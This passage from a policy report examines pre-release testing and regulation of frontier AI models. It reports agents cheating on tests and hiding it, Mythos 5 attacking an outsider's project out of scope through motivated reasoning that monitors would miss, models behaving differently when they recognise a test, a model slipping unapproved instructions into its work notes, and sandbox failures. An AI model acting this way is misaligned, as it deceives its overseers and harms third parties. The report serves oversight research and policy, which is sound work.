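| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The order at the top of the table may not mean much. If Gray Swan ran each scenario at most five times, each model had at most 125 runs, and a single cheating run would change its rate by at least 0.8 percentage points. Repeating the test could then easily reverse the order of the two OpenAI models. The gap between 4% and 50%, however, is far too large to be chance. Google's models range from 8% to 63%, so knowing who developed a model is a poor substitute for testing it.

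A business could use these figures to choose a supplier, but not to forecast how often an agent will cheat, because an agent that cheats in 4% of scenarios built to tempt it will probably cheat less often on routine work. The rates are still high enough to matter to a company that runs thousands of tasks a day. There is no agreed rate below which a model passes.

Testing for cheating in one setting may reveal little about cheating in another. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in AISI's hacking tests in July cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how much it cheated, and concluded that cheating depends largely on the details of a model's training, including its alignment training. A developer therefore cannot assume that a new model will behave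 as the last one did.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) discusses the view that small-scale cheating is a warning about settings where more is at stake. That seems plausible, but a low rate of cheating is weaker evidence of good conduct than a high rate is of bad conduct. GPT-6 Astra cheated far less than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own test, but it tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders far more often than Sol in AISI's simulations of supply-chain attacks. If a release gate had used only one of these tests, the models' ranking would have depended on which one.

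Such behaviour also occurs outside tests. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and in 25 of them the agents both overstepped the task and used deception. The list can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many tasks went well or how many incidents went unnoticed, but it can help testers write realistic scenarios.

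### When a model recognises the test

A test of conduct assumes that the model would behave the same way if nobody were testing it. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do to real people, so the test exaggerates the danger. If it suspects that testers are checking its conduct, it may behave better than usual, and the test understates the danger.

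AISI's follow-up investigation of the July incident faced both problems. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas" invented for the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the model attacked because it believed this, or found a reason to believe it in order to finish the task.

When an agent's record grows too long for the model to handle, software replaces it with a summary and the agent continues from there. The researchers used this mechanism by stopping the record just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and adding facts to the summary that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue, with another AI simulating responses from the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer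 and the scope of the task.

When questioned after about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with 16 added facts. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was not real. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid reasons, all favouring the conclusion that allowed the attack to go ahead. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the training probably rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, though they did not have the training details to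 check.

This is a problem for control arguments as well as alignment arguments. Many monitors read a model's reasoning and may accept a false excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning seemed to justify what it did.

The researchers then tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges in which attacking an outsider might help. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rates were 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried to.

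Anthropic's newer models appear much safer than Mythos 5 on this test, but they were also far more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not determine how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. If release had depended only on passing the test, a better-aligned model and one that had merely recognised the test would both have passed.

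Astra had the opposite problem. In 89% of runs it stated, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked more readily than it would have on the real internet. Sol stated this in 24% of runs and every other model in fewer than 10%. Attacking still went beyond Astra's instructions, whether or not the targets were real.

A model may also score zero because it lacked the opportunity to attack. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not go through with an attack, the main reason they gave in their reasoning was that it looked impractical, for example because they could not create an account. The newer Claude models, Sol and Astra mostly reasoned that an attack was out of scope or harmful. GPT-5.5's perfect score is therefore less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, at least on this point, although Opus 5.5 may have been better at recognising that it was being tested.

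Earlier safety reports have the same difficulty. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no research sabotage by a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, but it also found that models could tell tests from real use when prompted. In April 2026, AISI reported that neither Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, nor Claude Opus 4.7 had spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, though it could not rule out that they were behaving differently because they knew they were being tested.

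Testers have several partial ways to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested. They search the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion and publish the rate. AISI left Astra out of its replays of the July incident because Astra's awareness of being tested was too high for the results to mean much. Testers also ask the model afterwards what the test was for. When asked, Mythos 5 identified a test of alignment 45% of the time, although it had mentioned the possibility in only 2% of runs, so the absence of such mentions is weak evidence that a model doesn't suspect a test.

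Another approach is to build tests from real work. Anthropic replayed the July incident from a point in the actual record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. AISI is also trying to make its simulations more realistic.

Evaluation rules could require developers to report results separately for runs in which the model said it suspected a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 6 of 1,000 runs, a rate of 0.6%. If it said it suspected a test in 700 runs and behaved well in all of them, the six failures came from the other 300, a rate of 2%. The 2% figure is probably the better guide to real use, though the model may have suspected a test in some of those 300 runs without saying so.

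Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's output includes a claim that its surroundings are simulated, partly because some models also produce such claims in real use. A failed test is therefore a good reason to hold a model back, while a pass gives only modest support for releasing it.

### Security

A model that passes every other test can still do harm if someone steals it and removes its safeguards. So the developer has to show that neither outsiders nor its own staff could easily copy the weights, and that a model under test or in internal use cannot reach systems it should not. The usual test of security is to hire people to try to break in. Testers also put the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and see whether it gets out. AISI published a benchmark for sandbox escapes in March 2026.

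The known failures have often been simpler than an escape. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude reached real systems on the internet during hacking tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. To look for other incidents, Anthropic scanned its test records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million records flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

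A security check should cover how each test is configured, how secure its sandbox is, and how much a model can learn from inside. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

A pass would show that the attackers the company hired did not get in with the skills and time they had. It would not show that the weights are safe from a better-funded state or an employee with legitimate access. There is no common standard for how strong an attacker the weights must withstand, and companies have a good reason not to publish the details, because they would help a thief.

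### Regression tests

The next check, the regression test, is mainly for customers. The difficulty is deciding how large a loss should count as a failure and how certain a tester must be that the loss is real.

Suppose the old version passes 950 of 1,000 tasks and the new one 935. The pass rate has fallen from 95.0% to 93.5%, a loss of 1.5 points. Another 1,000 tasks of the same kind would give a somewhat different result, so the tester works out a range of plausible values. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

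√(0.950 × 0.050 / 1,000 + 0.935 × 0.065 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0104, or 1.04 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured change, from about −3.5 points to +0.5.

The interval includes zero, so the loss is not statistically significant, and a developer could correctly report that the test "found no significant regression". But the test doesn't show that the loss is small enough for a customer who can tolerate at most 3 points, because a loss of 3.5 points is still plausible. This version would fail a rule that requires the whole interval to lie above −3. Medical researchers use the same kind of rule, called a non-inferiority test, to check that a cheaper drug is not much worse than the standard one.

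The two rules also give the developer opposite incentives about how many tasks to run. If a version fails only when the loss is significant, a developer can pass more easily by running fewer tasks. With 100 tasks, a fall from 95 passes to 90 would not be significant, because the interval for the change runs from about −12 to +2 points. Under the 3-point rule, a small test has a wide interval and fails, so the developer has to run enough tasks to show that the loss is small.

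This caution means a new version can fail even when it is as good as the old one. If both had a true pass rate of 95%, the new version would still fail the 3-point rule by chance in about 13% of tests with 1,000 tasks. The developer could reduce that risk by using more tasks.

It can also get a narrower interval from the same tasks by comparing the versions one task at a time. Suppose 25 tasks went from pass to fail and 10 from fail to pass. The net loss is still 15, but because only 35 results changed, the interval narrows to about −2.7 to −0.3. The new version now passes the 3-point rule, even though the loss is statistically significant. The customer can be fairly sure that the new version is worse, but not by more than the customer agreed to accept. If more than about 58 results had changed, with the same net loss, the version would fail.

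The tolerance has to depend on the work, since a three-point loss may be acceptable for drafting advertisements but ruinous for reading invoices. An average can also hide a large drop in one kind of work, as Mercor found with fault diagnosis after Anthropic tightened Fable 5's filter. A useful evaluation would therefore give separate results for each kind of task and let customers set their own limits. A pass shows that the loss on the tested tasks is probably within the tolerance, which is of little use to a business whose tasks are different.

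### Writing down the reasons

The test results alone don't determine whether the model should be released. The safety case has to state which dangers the developer considered, whether it relies on inability, control or alignment for each one, and which results support that. A reader could then see, for example, that a company relies on filters to stop its model from helping with biological weapons, and look up how quickly red teamers got past them.

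Stelling and colleagues describe a good form for such commitments, which pairs a measure of danger with a measure of protection. If the model scores above a certain level on a dangerous task, its safeguards must meet a certain standard, and if they can't, the company pauses. Both thresholds depend on how much risk the company will accept, which companies have been vague about. All twelve policies the researchers assessed in 2025 scored below 25% on defining that limit. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

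Part of the reason is that the science is unsettled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points to a lack of stable scientific consensus and argues that some emerging safety practices do not fit established ways of managing risk. An engineer can often estimate a valve's failure rate from records of many similar valves, but nobody has comparable records that link a 2.9% jailbreak rate to the number of attacks it would make possible.

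Pass marks are therefore more settled for some checks than for others. Anyone can check whether the tested version is the released one, and customers can set their own limits for regression. Each developer sets its own threshold for dangerous abilities, sometimes by comparison with human experts. There is no agreed pass mark for how well safeguards resist attack, how agents behave or how secure the weights are, although the public depends most on these checks.

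A law could still require developers to write down their pass marks before testing and publish them with the results. This would stop a company from choosing its pass mark after seeing the score and let outsiders compare companies' pass marks, though it would not make a lenient one stricter. A company that released a model that had missed its pass mark would have to explain why in the safety case.

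### Release in stages, with a way back

Even thorough tests will miss some problems, because users do things testers did not think of. Real use also contains fewer signs of a test, although some models still treat it as a possible test. The last step is therefore a staged release.

Anthropic has released its Mythos models in stages. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview only to Project Glasswing partners, and after the June suspension it restored Mythos 5 first to a limited group of approved American organisations. The government forced that suspension, which was not a response to any warning sign from early users.

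A gate would have to define the stages of release more precisely. The developer would state in advance how many people get the model at each stage, how long each stage lasts, which signals it will watch, and which result would make it withdraw the model. Someone would need the authority to withdraw it without waiting for a meeting. OpenAI took only days to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, but the update had already reached hundreds of millions of people, most of whom would not have received it under a slower schedule.

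This step protects customers better than it protects the public. An early group of ordinary businesses will soon notice broken formats, refused requests and agents that delete the wrong files. They are much less likely to discover that the model can help make a weapon, because hardly any of them will try. Vetted partners are even less likely to misuse the model, since the developer chose them for being trustworthy. A first stage without problems is therefore good evidence about reliability but weak evidence about misuse. To judge the risk of misuse, the developer has to rely on the earlier attacks on its safeguards.

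The developer must also be able to reverse the release. The old version must keep running until the last stage is over, and customers who have changed their prompts for the new model must be able to restore their old ones. The developer can't reverse the release of an open-weight model after publishing the weights.

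## Who would run the tests, and who could stop a release

At present, the developer both runs the tests and decides whether the results allow a release. Most proposals for a pre-release gate would give at least one of these jobs to someone else, and they disagree mainly about whom.

There are five main candidates. The table compares them as they stood in late 2026, when the industry-funded body was still only a proposal.

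| Tester | Access to the model | Skill | Independence | Speed | Power to stop a launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | High | None | Fast | Full |
| Paid outside evaluator | Whatever the company allows | High, but few people | Partial | Often only days to work | None |
| Assessors inside the company | Broad, within an agreed scope | High | Partial | Can start before the model is finished | None |
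| Industry-funded body | Voluntary at first | Could pay for it | Depends on its board | Up to 30 days | None at first, then a required pass |
| US government agency | Voluntary | Small staff, classified knowledge | Independent of companies, not of politicians | Depends on staffing | None over releases in general |

### The developer as its own gatekeeper

Developers sometimes hold models back. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* reports that in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI delayed a new model after tests found that it deceived users and exceeded what they had authorised. The model misrepresented its actions more often than earlier products did. During training it had sometimes slipped unapproved instructions into notes summarising its work, and in one note it wrote that it was "freed" and answered to no one. OpenAI said this was extremely rare. No outside body could have acted as quickly,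 because OpenAI had the model, its training records and the engineers who could fix it.

Outsiders usually hear of a cancelled launch only if the company announces it, and they cannot count the launches that a stricter judge would have cancelled. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is meant to strengthen the companies' own checks. (The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence.") According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), each company promises four layers of control, in which staff monitor the models, an internal team checks the monitoring, outside auditors check both, and an independent board committee reviews the audits and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

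The committee could in principle stop a launch, since a board can overrule its executives. But the Accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", has no enforcement mechanism, and a company that ignored its auditors would not be breaking the law.

### Testers who need an invitation

Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models before launch because developers let them. Some testers told Axios in the summer of 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said the short windows and capped connections both result from companies giving access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side".

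Evaluators know that a company may not give them its next model if they publish a harsh report, and this could influence them even if no company ever makes a threat. It would be hard to prove that this has softened any particular report, because the only effect might be that the evaluator decided not to ask a certain question.

Good tests are also expensive. A company asked the evaluation firm EquiStamp to build a harder hacking benchmark from serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, EquiStamp's chief executive, told Axios that a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments are among the other bidders. At those prices, buying 20 flaws for a test would cost $1 million to $2 million. One developer suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would have meant testing a hacking model on other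 people's systems.

Evaluators also have a conflict of interest when the company they evaluate pays them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated those bonds. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy call this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

Whether a company chooses its evaluator can matter as much as whether it pays the evaluator. Suppose a borderline model has an even chance of passing with any one evaluator, and the company can privately try five. If their judgments are independent, all five would fail the model only 1 time in 32, so the company would get at least one pass 97% of the time. If an agency assigned one evaluator at random, the model would pass half the time. Real evaluators would agree more often than independent ones would, which would shrink the gap but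 not close it.

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules against this in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of recommendations to governments. Evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer. They would see unredacted safety reports and the company's most capable models, and could publish almost anything except confidential details. A government agency could rate the evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, and a common industry fund could pay them. The agency could also treat it as a violation if a developer gave evaluators too little time or access, which would address the complaint that testers get only days.

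### Assessors inside the company

Developers have recently begun to let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six METR staff nearly the same access as its own employees, and compared them to the examiners that supervisors station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

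Having evaluators work inside the company suits the dangers that arise before release. They can examine a partly trained model, ask staff about a strange result and learn which tests the staff dropped. An outsider with limited access to the model can do none of these things.

Outside evaluators of AI models have less power than bank examiners. A bank cannot send its examiners away, and the agency that employs them can order the bank to stop a risky practice. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) points out that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest tying access to multiyear funding in one agreement, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either. A law could go further and require a regulator's consent before a company removes an evaluator.

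### What went wrong at Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before airlines can fly it. It doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it has long authorised some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. Boeing selected and paid the employees who did this for the 737 MAX.

The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In the early design, the software could move the stabiliser on the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees in 2016, after flight tests, and some of the FAA engineers who had reviewed the software did not know about the change. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

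Boeing later admitted, in a settlement with US prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. A House committee published a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees working on the FAA's behalf reported undue pressure. In 2020 Congress tightened the system, and the FAA must now approve the individuals who act for it.

The FAA had the legal power to refuse a certificate, which most AI evaluators lack, but this did not help because the people using that power did not know what they were approving. An AI regulator that relied on a developer's description of its model could make the same mistake. It could also approve one version while the company released another, unless the testers had recorded exactly what they tested.

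METR's staff at Anthropic are in a better position than Boeing's representatives were, because METR employs them. But they depend on Anthropic for their access, so a regulator that relied on them should also run some tests itself and hear directly from Anthropic's engineers.

### An industry-funded standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation funded by American brokerage firms. It writes rules for them and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

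In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wants the new body to set benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier, whatever country they come from and whether or not their weights are open. Smaller models from startups and universities would be exempt. The body would test for hacking, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safety measures, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories where national security is involved. It would update its tests perhaps every quarter. At first it would consult the companies about the tests, but eventually it would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

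Companies would begin by voluntarily submitting models up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass it before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis does not say who would decide when the assessment had met that standard, or by what measure. If the companies had a large say in that decision, they could keep the scheme voluntary indefinitely. TechCentral quotes Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, as saying that without compulsion the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard". Wheeler has also said that comparable international bodies worked because breaking their rules carried real penalties.

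The main attraction of this design is that companies can pay for salaries that compete with their own and for the computing power that large tests need. The main objection is that this funding could give them influence over the tests. FINRA addresses this by having more public members than industry members on its board, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. They would prefer that neutral funders pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, companies pay for shared testing equipment, and research institutes and nonprofits do the evaluations, so that a company could fund the laboratory without influencing the pass mark.

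A body that examines every leading developer's unreleased models would hold secrets of a kind FINRA never has, and foreign spies would want them. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: ratings for the public, detailed findings for the company, and classified details for cleared officials.

Elon Musk of xAI and the chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed the proposal within about a day. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the administration was then considering an independent regulator of this kind. The SEC would have overseen it, according to Fortune (2026), because it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such bodies. The SEC has no particular expertise in viruses or hacking, so it could check whether the regulator followed its own rules but probably not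 whether the regulator's tests were any good.

Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year. Instead, the White House chose self-policing in September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as apparently going "in the other direction" from the White House's June policy of government scrutiny. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February 2027.

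### Government testing by agreement

The US government already tests models before release, but it cannot require companies to take part. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. The centre focuses on hacking, biology and chemical weapons, where officials may know things about real attackers that private firms do not. No statute established the centre, so a future Commerce secretary could close it, and the companies could stop cooperating.

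The centre has become weaker since then. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its safety reports. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, AISI, gets. The hacking test with 20 secret flaws would use between a tenth and a fifth of CAISSI's annual budget.

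Two former officials also told the news agency that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Some people think this could bring the centre more money and influence, while others fear that officials will soften or hide findings that embarrass the industry.

A public agency that is independent of the companies can still depend on politicians. In the spring the White House pushed out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, which reportedly worried White House officials. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in March. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". If the same administration could veto releases, a company in Anthropic's position would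 have good reason to doubt it would get a fair review.

### The June executive order

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the main role to the security agencies. It told them to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, consulting other officials, decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

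The 30 days come before the partner stage, so a review could precede limited programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which a check at public launch would miss. But the benchmark covers only hacking. The order does not say how officials should select the trusted partners, though early access to such a model could be a commercial advantage. It says that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

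Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days. Lawyers writing on Mondaq call the reduction to 30 days a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation. They add that the scheme may become nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that stays out risks official suspicion and harm to its reputation.

Officials completed the framework by the order's deadline at the start of August. A White House official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details of the framework's contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the government was still only inviting companies to take part. It makes sense to keep the benchmark secret, since publishing a test of hacking skill would help attackers and let developers train for it. The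 secrecy about the rules is harder to justify, because a company cannot plan a launch around a procedure it has not seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat rivals equally.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

Ten days after the order ruled out mandatory approval, the government took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 off the market. Anthropic had launched both models on 9 June. Before the launch, US officials, Britain's AISI, private firms and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that none found a universal jailbreak.

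The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from the models, including Anthropic employees who are not US citizens, as Fortune reported the next day. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Its customers had no notice, and a business that had tested its software on a fixed snapshot of Fable 5 lost access to that snapshot as well.

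The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, in which someone asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company argued that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop all new releases. The Institute for Law & AI declined to say whether the decision was wise, since that depends on a disputed judgment of how serious the jailbreak was. But it called the result a de facto licensing regime and thought Congress urgently needed to write a proper one.

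The episode counts against the idea that testing before release settles the matter. Government testers had examined Fable's safeguards, but their work did not end in a decision, so it did not protect Anthropic when researchers at Amazon found something new within three days of launch. Nobody had agreed beforehand how bad a jailbreak must be to count as a failure, who would judge it, or how a company could respond. The government's power to act came from laws written for exports, and according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, no earlier American use of export controls of this kind was publicly known.

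The government had some reason to act quickly, because a hearing two weeks later would have been too late if the jailbreak had unlocked serious hacking abilities. A settled procedure could still allow a fast emergency suspension, which would lapse after a few days unless officials gave written reasons and a court or review panel upheld it. Anthropic got its models back through negotiation after almost three weeks.

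While Anthropic's models were still suspended, the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as DW reports, and the general launch was delayed. Anthropic promised to give federal reviewers early access to its future frontier models and to assign research teams to work with them, according to a Fortune report on the models' return. It also proposed that the industry adopt a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. That scale would supply part of the missing standard, though the companies would write it.

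The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that export controls had become "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any inconvenient company. TechCentral adds that Hassabis's standards body would not remove that power. A developer could pass the new assessment and still receive another Friday-evening letter, unless Congress limited what the Commerce Department can do after a developer passes.

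### Proposals for a real veto

Amodei compares AI with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, but American law treats the three very differently. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the government tests some of them and can order recalls. Airliners need a government certificate, though the manufacturer does much of the checking. A drug company needs the regulator's approval before it can sell a drug. Proposals for an AI veto cover the same range, and much depends on what happens to a release if the regulator does nothing.

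| Proposal | Who tests | What stops a release | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Security agencies, if the developer agrees | Nothing | Release goes ahead |
| Hassabis, later stage | Industry-funded body | Failing its assessment | No release |
| Amodei | Agency or authorised private evaluators | A government decision | Testing is still compulsory |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluator | A federal judge | Release goes ahead |
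| Hawley and Blumenthal | Energy Department | The developer's failure to comply | No release without taking part |
| Hinton | Companies, for an independent authority | The authority's refusal | No release |

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes an agency like the FAA. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests found an unacceptable risk in any of the four. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the power to block releases from the first day as the main difference from Hassabis's plan. Under OpenAI's plan, published eight days before Anthropic's framework, the evaluator could not block deployment, according to a commentary by the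 Institute for Security and Technology.

Anthropic's framework, published with Amodei's essay, would limit that power more tightly. It would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. The agency could act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. The violations include missing reports, an evaluator who is unqualified, has a conflict of interest, or lacks enough time or access, and a finding by the developer or the evaluator that the deployed models pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency might have to sue instead of issuing an order itself, though it could impose temporary measures if a catastrophe was imminent.

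These limits would have made the Fable 5 directive much harder to issue. But they also make the outcome depend heavily on the evaluator. If the developer hires a lenient one that finds no significant risk, the agency can object to the evaluator's qualifications or access but not to its conclusion. Random assignment would keep developers from choosing their own evaluators, but the framework offers it only as an option.

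Evaluators would examine the developer's latest risk report, which Anthropic wants every six months, along with its most capable models. A company could release several models between reports, so the review would be closer to a regular audit with a veto than to a check before each release.

Anthropic later took a draft bill to Congress. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the government could block a release only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of human control. An evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours to report such a danger. The department would then take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, D.C., who would decide whether to block the release. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s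 proposed AI safety bill* adds that the company could pay the evaluator as long as the payment did not affect its independence, and that no other federal agency could order a release stopped.

Having a judge decide protects companies from political favouritism, and the burden of proof falls on the government. Because the evidence is so uncertain, an expert who believes that a model makes a biological weapon easier to build may still be unable to swear that the danger is imminent, so in a close case the model would go on sale. The bill would also do nothing for business customers, since an update that ruined a company's accounts would fall far short of the threshold. The Fable 5 directive came from the Commerce Department, so making Commerce the only agency that could stop a release would not prevent a repeat unless the bill also barred the department from using export controls to avoid the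 judge.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that relies less on judgment about risk. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Energy Department would test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could deploy a covered model, or publish its weights, unless the developer was complying with the programme. The department would attack the models with techniques at least as strong as those it expected from real attackers, and send the developer a report.

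The penalty applies to companies that refuse to take part, so a model could do badly in the tests and still go on sale, at least until Congress acts on the permanent plan that the department would have to submit within 360 days. The fine of at least $1 million a day comes to a minimum of $365 million a year. That is less than 1% of the income of a company that earns $50 billion, so such a company could choose to pay the minimum fine rather than give the government its model's weights. Biometric Update thinks the fine would hurt even the largest companies, but these figures make that doubtful.

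The Energy Department runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers and has long handled nuclear secrets, so it could test a model without relying on the developer's equipment. It has less obvious expertise in how chatbots treat their users.

A draft House bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would assign the testing to licensed private auditors and would not require government approval before deployment, according to the American Action Forum. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that private firms could gradually take over the testing, but says the government must keep the authority to act when those firms fail. Congress had passed none of these bills by the start of December 2026.

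Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, proposes the strictest rule. He told The Guardian that a company should have to give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for drugs. In Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, Hinton gives the example of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects.

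Thalidomide's history in the United States shows how much the default matters. When the manufacturer's American partner applied to sell it in 1960, the law allowed a new drug onto the market automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept replying that the application was incomplete, which restarted the clock each time, until reports of birth defects arrived from Europe. A less stubborn reviewer could have let the drug through by doing nothing. In 1962 Congress removed the automatic approval and began to require evidence that a drug works.

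Hinton's standard is also the only one of these that would weigh benefits, so in principle it could cover a model that is safe but useless. But the FDA approves a drug for particular uses, with trials designed around them, and a general-purpose model has no set list of uses. Amodei estimates that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, while Anthropic withdrew Claude Opus 4.1 a year after releasing it. An AI authority could still put the burden of proof on the company, but it would have to accept evidence that can be gathered much faster than in a clinical trial.

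### How long the queue would get

Any of the designs that make a company wait for a result would need enough testers. Suppose one team reviews every model, each review takes 30 days, and a new model arrives every 21 days. The team falls nine days further behind with each model, so the *n*th model waits

9 × (*n* − 1) days

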